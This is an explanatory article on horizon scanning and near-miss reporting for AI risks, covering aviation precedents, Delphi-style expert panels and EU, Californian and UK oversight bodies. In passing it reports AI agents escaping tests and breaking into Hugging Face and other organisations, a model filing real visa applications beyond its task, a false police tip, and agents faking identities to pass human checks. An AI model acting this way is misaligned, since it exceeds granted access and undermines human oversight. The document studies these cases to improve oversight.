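# Horizon scanning for emerging AI risks and near-miss reporting for AI incidents

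## What horizon scanning and near-miss reporting are

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of risks or changes that few people yet recognise, followed by sorting and ranking the findings. Near-miss reporting is the collection of reports about events that could have caused harm but did not, so that people can fix the causes. Conservation scientists and public-health bodies have used horizon scanning for years, and airlines and hospitals collect near-miss reports. Both practices are now entering the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because they can reveal dangers before anyone is hurt.

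### Searching for what nobody has listed

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes horizon scanning as a kind of crowd-sourcing. Many people gather information, and a community of practitioners sorts, verifies and analyses it for early indications of threats, opportunities and research questions. They gather weak signals, which are early pieces of evidence that something new may be developing. The work is hard because these signals are ambiguous. For example, a scanning system that guides Australian biosecurity policy once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm. The report had no obvious connection to Australia, but the farm had bought second-hand equipment from a French farm struck by the disease. Further searching showed that oyster businesses ruined by the virus were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia changed its rules to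 require decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

CSER distinguishes exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which gathers more signals about an issue already on the list. In the oyster story, the odd report from Britain was an exploratory find, and the search for equipment sales was issue-centred.

Horizon scanning is the search for dangers that nobody has yet turned into a question or a test, whereas forecasting and evaluation start from dangers somebody has already thought of. A forecaster estimates the probability of a stated event, such as an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) breaking into a hospital's network before 2028. An evaluation tests for a known risk, for instance by putting a model in a sealed computer environment and counting the runs in which it gets out. The three methods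 overlap somewhat. CSER's scans collect some numbers from experts, though mostly about when an issue might emerge and how high a priority further research deserves, and an evaluation can reveal a risk its designers hadn't considered.

Scanners can't measure which weak signals matter, so they rely on expert judgement. The best-known way to organise this judgement is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds and see feedback on the group's answers before each revision. Some recent proposals replace the experts with a simulated panel of language-model instances, each prompted to answer as a different expert would. A warning is useful only if its lead time, the time between the warning and the event it warned of, is long enough for people to act.

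### From hazard to harm

Near-miss reporting needs a way to describe how far an event got. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, took one from the literature of safety science. It has four stages:

- A **hazard** is a condition of a system that could contribute to harm, such as a wrongly set permission, before any event has occurred.
- A **situation** is a hazard in an environment where it could do harm.
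- A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not.
- A **harm event** is an event that did cause harm.

Wei and Heim use "incident" to mean either a near miss or a harm event. They exclude hazards and situations, because nothing has happened yet.

A 1974 landing approach near Washington shows the whole sequence. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (NTSB, 2022, online copy from the Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) describes two hazards. Pilots and controllers misunderstood each other over certain air traffic terms, and the profile view on the chart for one Dulles Airport approach showed altitude restrictions poorly. The FAA had known about the terminology problem for several years. These hazards became a situation when a controller cleared an aircraft for the approach while it was 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes.

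A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance and narrowly missed a Virginia mountaintop. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they discovered this only after landing, so their own vigilance cannot have saved them. Six weeks later, on 1 December, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 descended too early to 1,800 feet on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

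According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), United had just set up an internal programme for anonymous reports, and the crew used it to report the near miss. United warned its other pilots, and someone notified the FAA. But the industry had no accepted way to get the warning quickly to pilots at other airlines, so nobody outside United could use the six weeks of lead time before the crash.

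In Wei and Heim's AI examples, a dangerous capability that testers find in a model is a hazard, and releasing that model publicly creates a situation. If the model then produces a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss. The removal acted as a barrier, which is a safeguard between a hazard and harm. Other barriers for AI include isolating a model from networks during testing and requiring human approval for certain actions. It matters whether a barrier or luck prevented the harm. A near miss stopped by a barrier is some evidence that the barrier works, whereas the United flight provided no such evidence.

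Wei and Heim also infer from these stages that developers can find hazards by testing, before anything goes wrong, but that incidents come to light only after a system has interacted with its surroundings. The people who see incidents are often users or outsiders who took no part in testing.

The terms have no settled definitions, and the differences can mislead readers. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that in aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. A newer US government definition does not depend on harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the National Institute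 of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with two security agencies, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that a "control near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

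The two scales can therefore classify the same event differently. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model being tested at Anthropic, an AI developer, failed to load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. This is a near miss on Wei and Heim's scale, but it looks like a full control incident on the government's.

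### Why anyone collects events that did no harm

Advocates of near-miss reporting usually argue that near misses happen more often than harm events, share causes with them, and are easier for witnesses to discuss freely. These claims are plausible but not guaranteed to hold.

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. A hospital that studied only its injuries would therefore miss most of the evidence. The study's percentages depend on which incidents staff report, however, and Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be similarly valuable for AI if they occur in similar proportions.

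It is unclear from the figures so far how common AI near misses are. OpenAI, Anthropic and independent specialists are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the US outlet Axios. Most known cases did no real damage, but a considerable share came from tests in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. A provoked failure inside a sealed environment is evidence of a hazard rather than a near miss. Near misses may also be common but go uncollected because developers don't notice them. Hoefer mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company detected only in late September.

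Dulles is the ideal example of a near miss and a crash with a shared cause, because both crews misunderstood the same approach in the same way but had different luck. It is much less clear whether AI failures share causes like this. Wei and Heim cite only one study, from 1999, for the general claim that fewer near misses can mean fewer harm events, which is thin support for such an important assumption. A developer could eliminate every case of an agent submitting the wrong web form and learn nothing about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A disaster with no smaller version beforehand would also provide no near misses to learn from. Hoefer makes the more modest claim that a body of reports could show which control failures recur and which alarming events rarely progress towards harm, which would at least test the assumption.

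Near misses can also be easier to report candidly, because when nobody is hurt, there is no victim to compensate and less reason to look for a culprit. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. Reporting schemes try to encourage candour further by promising to protect reporters' identities. A confidential report identifies its author only to the receiving body, while an anonymous report does not identify its author at all. A safe harbour is a promise not to use a timely, candid report to punish the reporter, or to do so only in limited ways.

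Yet fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous schemes, as Wei and Heim note. Companies worry too because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want a frank account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Much therefore depends on the reporting threshold, which sets out the events people must or may report. If it covers only events that cause harm, people will report near misses only if they choose to.

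### Where the two practices come from

Horizon scanning grew out of futures studies, which explores possible futures, and environmental scanning, in which planners routinely monitor markets, technology and politics. RAND, the American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. CSER researchers have participated in or facilitated more recent scans covering global conservation, biological engineering and, for the World Health Organization, research that could be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

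The modern model for near-miss reporting came directly out of the Dulles crash. After the accident investigators commented on the need for a national system, the FAA announced a confidential, non-punitive programme in May 1975 and asked NASA to run it as a neutral party. According to NASA, the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System had four original objectives. The first was to let anyone in the national aviation system report confidentially. The other three were to store the reports, analyse them and communicate the results to those responsible for safety, which were the steps missing in 1974. The system had processed more than 338,000 reports by 1996, according to NASA ASRS, and Wei and Heim put the later total at over two million.

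The first AI incident database, McGregor's AI Incident Database, opened in 2020. Before that, he writes, individuals kept lists of AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub. The database drew on the US aviation accident database and the numbered public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It started with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, often several about the same incident. For example, 18 reports covered the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

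In May 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the reliance on published accounts. He argued that cataloguing press reports does not prevent incidents, whereas learning how somebody averted a serious one could help to avoid the next. He therefore proposed that those who design, develop and deploy AI systems should have incentives to report near misses and share what they know, and that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme could serve as a guide. Press reports do seem inadequate for this purpose, since a failure that almost happened inside a company is not usually news. It is less clear that his proposal would work. Wei and Heim question whether AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical information, would take part as willingly as the airlines did.

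### How they fit together

Horizon scanners look for what has not yet happened, and near-miss reports show them what has begun to happen. A near miss is about the best signal that issue-centred scanning can get. For example, if several developers report agents inventing false identities to get past a human check, scanners can ask where else people rely on such checks and what an agent could reach if it got through. Scans can also guide reporting. If scanners rank covert communication between agents as a serious concern, a reporting body has a reason to ask about it and perhaps to lower the threshold for reporting such events. Reports also give evaluators what Hoefer calls "actual behavior to test for".

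*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021 to 2025), proposes combining horizon scanning with near-miss reporting. Every week, technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. They would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation and write down the evidence for and against it. Their assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order further testing.

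The case for this council rests on warnings that institutions ignored before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the *Challenger* explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. The list omits warnings that were not followed by a disaster, and a weekly meeting would have to deal with many of these. The piece concedes that not every warning deserves drastic action, but offers no way to tell in advance which ones do.

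The matter became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late October, Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also listed intrusions into outside organisations by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during tests. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends extending reporting mandates to near misses.

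## How to run a horizon scan with experts

Unlike a near-miss report, a horizon scan has no event to start it, so someone has to decide what the scanners should look for and how they will choose among their findings. Conservation scientists have developed a routine for this through their annual scans. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe it step by step in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, and most of it applies to AI.

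### From a question to a long list

Organisers start by writing down a guiding question, the field and places it covers, how far ahead to look and who will use the answer. A trial run is worthwhile because it can show whether the topic is too broad. When the US Forest Service tried scanning for issues in "natural resources and the environment", the trial showed that it was, and the organisers narrowed the topic to forests. "Risks from AI" would probably be too broad as well. "Harms that AI agents could cause within three years, using access their operators gave them" is narrow enough for two scanners to agree on what belongs. The time span needs as much care. A six-month limit would mostly collect news, and a thirty-year span would leave almost any signal open to too many interpretations.

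People tend to find what they are used to looking at, so the scanners need different backgrounds. Wintle and colleagues warn that academics are easily over-represented when researchers run the scan, and suggest an open call for issues as one remedy. For the question about agents, the group might include a tester from an AI developer, a bank's fraud investigator, a hospital administrator and a moderator of a forum where users share ways to get around restrictions. CSER also wants people who differ in their prior beliefs. A group whose members all expect catastrophe, or all expect none, will agree too quickly.

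The scanners then read on their own for several months. For AI they would look at research papers, patents, user forums, incident reports and system cards, in which developers publish test results for a new model. Wintle and colleagues identify three weaknesses of online material: it appears some time after the event, much of it is behind paywalls or kept inside companies, and searching it takes keywords. A new kind of failure usually has no name yet, so it is hard to search for. For AI, the material kept inside companies may be a bigger problem. Anthropic was slow to notice its model's false police tip, and no outside scanner could have found it sooner by reading.

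Each scanner sends the facilitator short summaries of two to five issues, and the other scanners don't see who wrote them. A conservation panel has about 25 members, so this produces about 50 to 125 candidate issues.

Many of the issues experts suggest will already be well known, because experts drift towards famous, important topics even when the organisers have asked for obscure ones. It takes a firm chair to stop them. A simple check is to ask every panellist whether they had heard of each issue before, and to drop those that nearly all of them recognise. The panel can sometimes keep a famous topic by narrowing it. For example, it would drop "AI-assisted cyberattacks" but might keep "agents that leave instructions for later agents in shared files".

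### Scoring, arguing and scoring again

The panel now has to choose among the remaining summaries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists interpreting early signals among the difficulties of horizon scanning in its *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025. Panels deal with this difficulty by voting on the summaries.

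Conservation panellists give each issue one score for how well it combines novelty, plausibility and potential impact. Separate scores would reveal more, because the evidence that makes an issue look likely also makes it less novel. With a single score, the facilitator can't tell whether panellists marked an issue down because they doubted it or because they had already read about it.

The facilitator keeps about twice as many issues as the final list needs. Each panellist takes roughly five that somebody else proposed and looks for evidence on both sides. The organisers assign these issues to non-specialists, who they hope will have fewer preconceptions, and expect the specialists to speak up anyway. The group then meets to discuss every issue, still without knowing who proposed it, and each member scores the shortlist again in private. The conservation scientists publish the top 15. If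 a scan is meant to lead to change, each surviving issue also needs an owner, a named person or office who will collect further signals and decide by a set date whether to act, keep watching or drop it.

This routine is a variant of the Delphi method, each part of which corrects a fault of ordinary meetings. Experts first answer privately, which prevents the group from settling on the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior. The facilitator's anonymised summary then gives everyone the reasons as well as the numbers, so a fact that only one person knew can change the others' answers. According to CSER, experts with extreme answers must also justify them, which catches misreadings of the question and gives a lone expert a chance to persuade the others. The final revision lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

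Studies have found that Delphi groups forecast better than traditional meetings. Critics have objected since the 1970s that the method confuses opinion with systematic prediction. It does have a built-in bias, because only participants whose answers are outliers have to give reasons for them.

The IDEA protocol, which existential-risk researchers helped to develop, changes the part where people argue. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

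1. Participants investigate the question alone, so that each arrives with evidence and a view the others haven't influenced.
2. They discuss their differences directly in a workshop. In a classic Delphi they would only read one another's anonymised reasons, and nobody can put a follow-up question to a paragraph.
3. They estimate again, privately, so that a persuasive or senior colleague can't watch them do it.
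4. The facilitator aggregates the final answers, sometimes with further input from the group. Nobody has to reach consensus, so a participant who remains unconvinced has no reason to pretend otherwise.

CSER uses variations of IDEA in its own scans. Open discussion lets everyone learn who holds which view, and the private second estimate only partly offsets this drawback.

### Ten experts and four risks, with invented numbers

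Suppose ten experts score four candidate risks from 1 to 10, discuss them and score them again. The numbers here are invented. The last two scores in each row come from the panel's only specialists in automated laboratories, which run experiments to order.

| Candidate risk | Round 1 scores | Median | Round 2 scores | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents approve each other's payments | 7, 6, 8, 5, 7, 6, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 7 | 7, 7, 8, 6, 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 7 |
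| Many hospitals depend on one AI supplier | 6, 7, 5, 6, 8, 6, 5, 7, 6, 4 | 6 | 6, 7, 6, 6, 7, 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 |
| Agents trust expired web addresses that anyone can buy | 5, 4, 6, 7, 3, 5, 8, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Agents order experiments from laboratories that check the payment but not the experiment | 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 4 | 3, 4, 3, 5, 3, 6, 3, 4, 9, 9 | 4 |

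If the panel has room for two issues and ranks them by median, it keeps the payments and the hospitals. The laboratory orders finish last, although the two people who know such laboratories each give them a 9, higher than anyone scores any other issue. With ten scores, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth in order of size. It would still be 4 if both specialists had given the issue a 4. Ranking by mean would also leave the laboratory orders behind the expired addresses, with a second-round mean of 4.9 against 5.2.

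The organisers could add a rule that keeps any issue that at least two panellists still score 8 or higher after the discussion, whatever its median. The payments, already on the list, pass this test too, so the only change is that the laboratory orders return, either as a third entry or, if the list can't grow, in place of the hospitals. Because the rule uses second-round scores, the specialists will have heard the objections and stood by their view.

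Such a rule would be too generous in a bigger scan. Suppose there are 40 candidates, and ten experts each give 8 or more to one issue in ten purely as a matter of taste. The chance that at least two of them favour any given issue is about 26%, so ten or eleven of the 40 would pass on taste alone. Two high scores therefore shouldn't be enough. The organisers can also require each high scorer to write down how the harm would come about and what evidence would change their mind, then have somebody who scored the issue low check the claim. In the example, that person could phone a few laboratories and ask what they check before running an order. It also helps to fix the rule before anyone sees the scores, because a facilitator who knows them can choose a threshold that lets a favourite through.

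### What 272 experts made of 24 known risks

In the invented panel, eight people outvoted two who knew more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a real study, avoided this by letting experts rate severity only for the risks they knew about. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team recruited them through its own database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey.

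The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw how the others had answered, with anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated who was vulnerable and who was responsible on five-point scales.

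| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

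These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. Their order means very little, because only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if things carry on as usual, and none fell below 5% even with pragmatic efforts. They thought AI users and the public were most vulnerable, and held governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible.

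The headline finding in MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 risk domains "carry" a probability of 10% or more, and only the next line attributes this to the experts. The paper is more cautious, explaining that the figures are averages of what people believe and that small changes to the scale could push a risk across the 10% line. Two experts who gave the same probability may also have had different catastrophes in mind, since a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes (800 million deaths in one case), so the gap doesn't show which group was more accurate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that experts may worry most about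 the subject they work on, which is a drawback of letting specialists rate their own field.

On severity, the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. The typical expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but experts differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. When all of them could choose three top concerns from the full list, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity.

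For vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than a set share matched it exactly (60% in the paper's methods section, 50% in its supplement). By this measure, experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Part of this difference may come from the rule. When the median is the top score, more than half of the answers must also be the top score, so the second condition is automatically met or nearly met, which isn't the case when the median is in the middle of the scale.

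The study carefully ranks known risks, which is only half of a horizon scan. Its 24 risks came from an existing MIT catalogue, which had sorted 1,725 documented risks into groups, and the experts had no round in which to propose others. The groups are also very broad. A break-in with no human attacker, like the one at Hugging Face, could fall under dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals or risks from several agents interacting, and a high rank for any of these would not have shown that the networks on which developers test their agents needed inspecting.

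The least conventional item on the list was risks to the welfare of AI systems. Many experts didn't know how to rate it because none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI system. The team left the item out of its main figures and warned readers not to take its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. New issues often fit existing scales badly, so a panel looking for them should investigate when experts say they can't score an item.

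### Exploring the issues that survive

A shortlist describes each issue separately, in about a paragraph, so the next step is to work out what the issues could lead to and how they might combine. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, 2024) starts with scanning, extended to patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI, and then adds futures wheels, cross-impact analysis and scenarios called "Risk-Worlds".

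OECD OPSI's *Futures and foresight* explains how to draw a futures wheel. A group puts one signal of change at the centre, lists a few direct consequences in a ring around it, adds a second ring for the consequences of those, and then adds a third. The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a real website instead of a practice copy would be a good signal to put at the centre. The example that follows is an illustration, not a forecast.

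The direct consequences are that officials have to find and discard false applications, and developers look for ways to prevent a repeat. In the second ring, the agency adds stricter checks against automated filing, while developers build more convincing practice copies so that their agents have no reason to look for the original. In the third ring, the checks shut out applicants who depend on software to fill in forms, and agents trained on convincing copies have less reason to believe that any website is real, which makes the original mistake more likely. The exercise is meant to find loops like this one. A group that only ranked "agents act on live websites" against other risks would have had no occasion to notice that one of the obvious fixes could make things worse.

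Consequences in the wheel's outer ring are much less certain than those in the inner ring. If each step had an even chance of following from the last, a third-ring consequence would have a one-in-eight chance of happening. SecureSustain's *Risks on the horizon* sensibly sorts the risks from several such exercises into ten broad clusters. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) use simulated agents to work through the wheel for AI's long-term risks, because human judgement gets worse over longer horizons.

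In cross-impact analysis, experts consider what would happen if two signals occurred together. The visa model's forms were incomplete, and a clerk could spot them. If agents also began inventing identities to get past human checks, an agent that made both errors might file complete, plausible applications for people who don't exist. The number of pairs rises from six for four issues to 105 for fifteen, which is a good reason to cut the list first.

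The group then tests its plans in several imagined futures, called Risk-Worlds. For example, the group might test a rule that a person must approve every form before an agent submits it. In a world where agencies routinely accept filings from agents, people might approve hundreds of forms a day and stop reading them, which suggests limiting how many one person may approve in a day. In a world that bans such filings, the rule would bind careful operators but miss those who ignore the ban.

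It is hard to know how much to trust this exercise, because a well-told chain of consequences feels like evidence even when it isn't. OODA Loop's *Strategic foresight and scenario planning for emerging critical risks*, a trade-press summary of the OECD method, praises the method but notes that someone still has to decide subjectively which signals to analyze this way. If the panel dropped the laboratory orders at the scoring stage, for example, nobody will draw a wheel for them.

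### How a scan goes wrong

Organisers can check whether familiar issues dominate their shortlist by comparing it with the 24 MIT categories. If most entries match a category and add nothing more specific, the panel has repeated known risks, which may be useful for setting priorities but isn't scanning. Organisers can spot the problem earlier if they review the answers to "had you heard of this before?" ahead of the workshop.

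A panel's shared background is hard to recognise from inside, because its members can take their agreement as a sign that they are right. One warning sign is close agreement in the first round, before anyone has exchanged reasons. Facilitators can measure this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts rank the issues identically and close to 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. A high first-round value may mean that the evidence is clear, but if the experts also cite the same few papers, their agreement counts for little more than one expert's opinion. Large panels can have this problem too. In the MIT study, 79% of the experts who gave a region came from North America or Europe and two came from Africa. Only nine of the panel worked for a leading AI company, where many of the early signals would first appear.

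CSER advises organisers to secretly ask one or two participants to argue against any emerging consensus. This can disrupt easy agreement, though a devil's advocate from the same background as the rest of the group may not know the objections an outsider would raise.

The last way a scan can fail is that nobody acts on its findings. Wintle and colleagues note that scans no decision-maker asked for are more likely to lead to nothing, and that it is often unclear whose job it is to turn the findings into policy. Governments that rehearse for emerging risks can have this problem too. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* reports that Korea runs such exercises but could do more to connect them to its foresight work. An outsider can check for this failure in a few minutes by asking the organisers who is following each issue on last year's list and what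 they have found since. If the organisers have to look up what was on the list, nobody was responsible for following the issues.

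## Who scans for AI risks now, and how to check whether a scan worked

A few of the bodies that now scan for AI risks work under rules that require someone to respond to a warning. The rest publish or file their findings and leave readers to decide whether to respond.

### Scans that oblige somebody to respond

The European Union has the most formal kind of warning. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the law's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*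 (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has the capabilities those conditions require if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out what happens to an alert:

1. Panel members draft it, on their own initiative if they like. They must give the facts, their reasons for concern and a contact at the model's developer.
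2. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members has to approve, which means 31 of the current 60.
3. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.
4. The Office either uses its powers or closes the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or request measures from the developer.

The Office must therefore make a decision on each alert, but it may decide to do nothing. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses to get a company's documents for the panel.

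This procedure suits a well-documented problem with one model much better than it suits a weak signal. If agents from several companies all trusted expired web addresses, for example, the panel would have to attribute the risk to particular models before it could send an alert. A third of the panel can authorise a request for a company's documents, but only the member leading the task and two contributors may read them. If an alert depended on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have seen them. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who look for new risks on their own initiative are unpaid for that work.

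The Commission's published accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel may still have sent one, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but doesn't mention publishing alerts. So far the panel's known work has mostly followed events. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission, nearly three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026), in *The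 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked a more forward-looking question, about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The panel has had little time to do more. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission meant to rely on alerts from August 2025 to August 2026, before its full investigative powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months. The AI Office can now use its own powers without waiting for an alert, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An alert would matter most if the experts noticed something the Office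 had missed.

The EU also asks developers to scan their own models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led, agree to search for systemic risks before they put a model on the market. They first list the risks the model could pose, drawing on incidents and near misses, information from the AI Office or the scientific panel, and outside material such as literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with the public. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk to decide which are systemic. Four risks are always on the list: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

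For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the tests must be open-ended, so that they might reveal unexpected behaviour. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it has already written down. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and search for risks again.

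No other scan described here can stop a release so directly. However, the company that finds the risk also decides whether it is acceptable, and loses money if it decides it is not. The Code is also voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, although developers can use it to show that they comply with duties they already have by law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve safety meaningfully if enough developers adopt it. Several civil-society groups are less confident. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

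Two provisions of the Code would help with verification. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They must also leave a safety margin when they judge risks, and the Code suggests allowing for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that expected to reach a tier in two years and got there in eight months would have good reason to widen its margin. The AI Office can compare the estimates with what happened because it gets the full document. Outsiders may not be able to, since developers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

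### Scans that only inform

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. The summaries could be an unusually good source of early signals because a company may use a model for months before any outsider can try it.

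The filing rule puts the duty on the developer, though, and doesn't require the Office to answer a summary, compare it with those of other companies or pass on a warning. Developers file confidentially, so if three of them described the same odd behaviour, only the Office could notice. The schedule is also slow for this purpose, because a signal that appears the day after a filing can wait three months for the next one, unless it amounts to an incident that the developer must report separately.

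The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models itself. It has evaluated more than 30 since November 2023 and at first shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what advanced AI can do. Nobody is required to respond when the report shows a trend getting steeper. Sharing results privately with companies may have more effect, since a company that learns of a weak safeguard before release can still fix it.

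The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as areas the report covers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already decided to test for all of these, so the trends it reports are more useful for tracking known risks than for finding new ones.

The International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition appeared in February 2026, surveys research rather than testing models. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advisers representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025), published three months before the latest edition, explicitly states that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy. This probably makes it easier for so many governments to take part, but it also means none of them has committed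 to acting on a warning.

These bodies also share some of their experts. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung also worked on it, and all three sit on the EU's scientific panel. Agreement between these bodies about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no experts.

### How accurate past scans were

AI scans are too recent to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from older fields. The first global conservation scan, published in 2010, listed 15 issues. Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reassessed them in *Ten Years On*. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. They also surveyed 12 conservation organisations and found that awareness of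 and involvement in most of the issues had grown since 2009.

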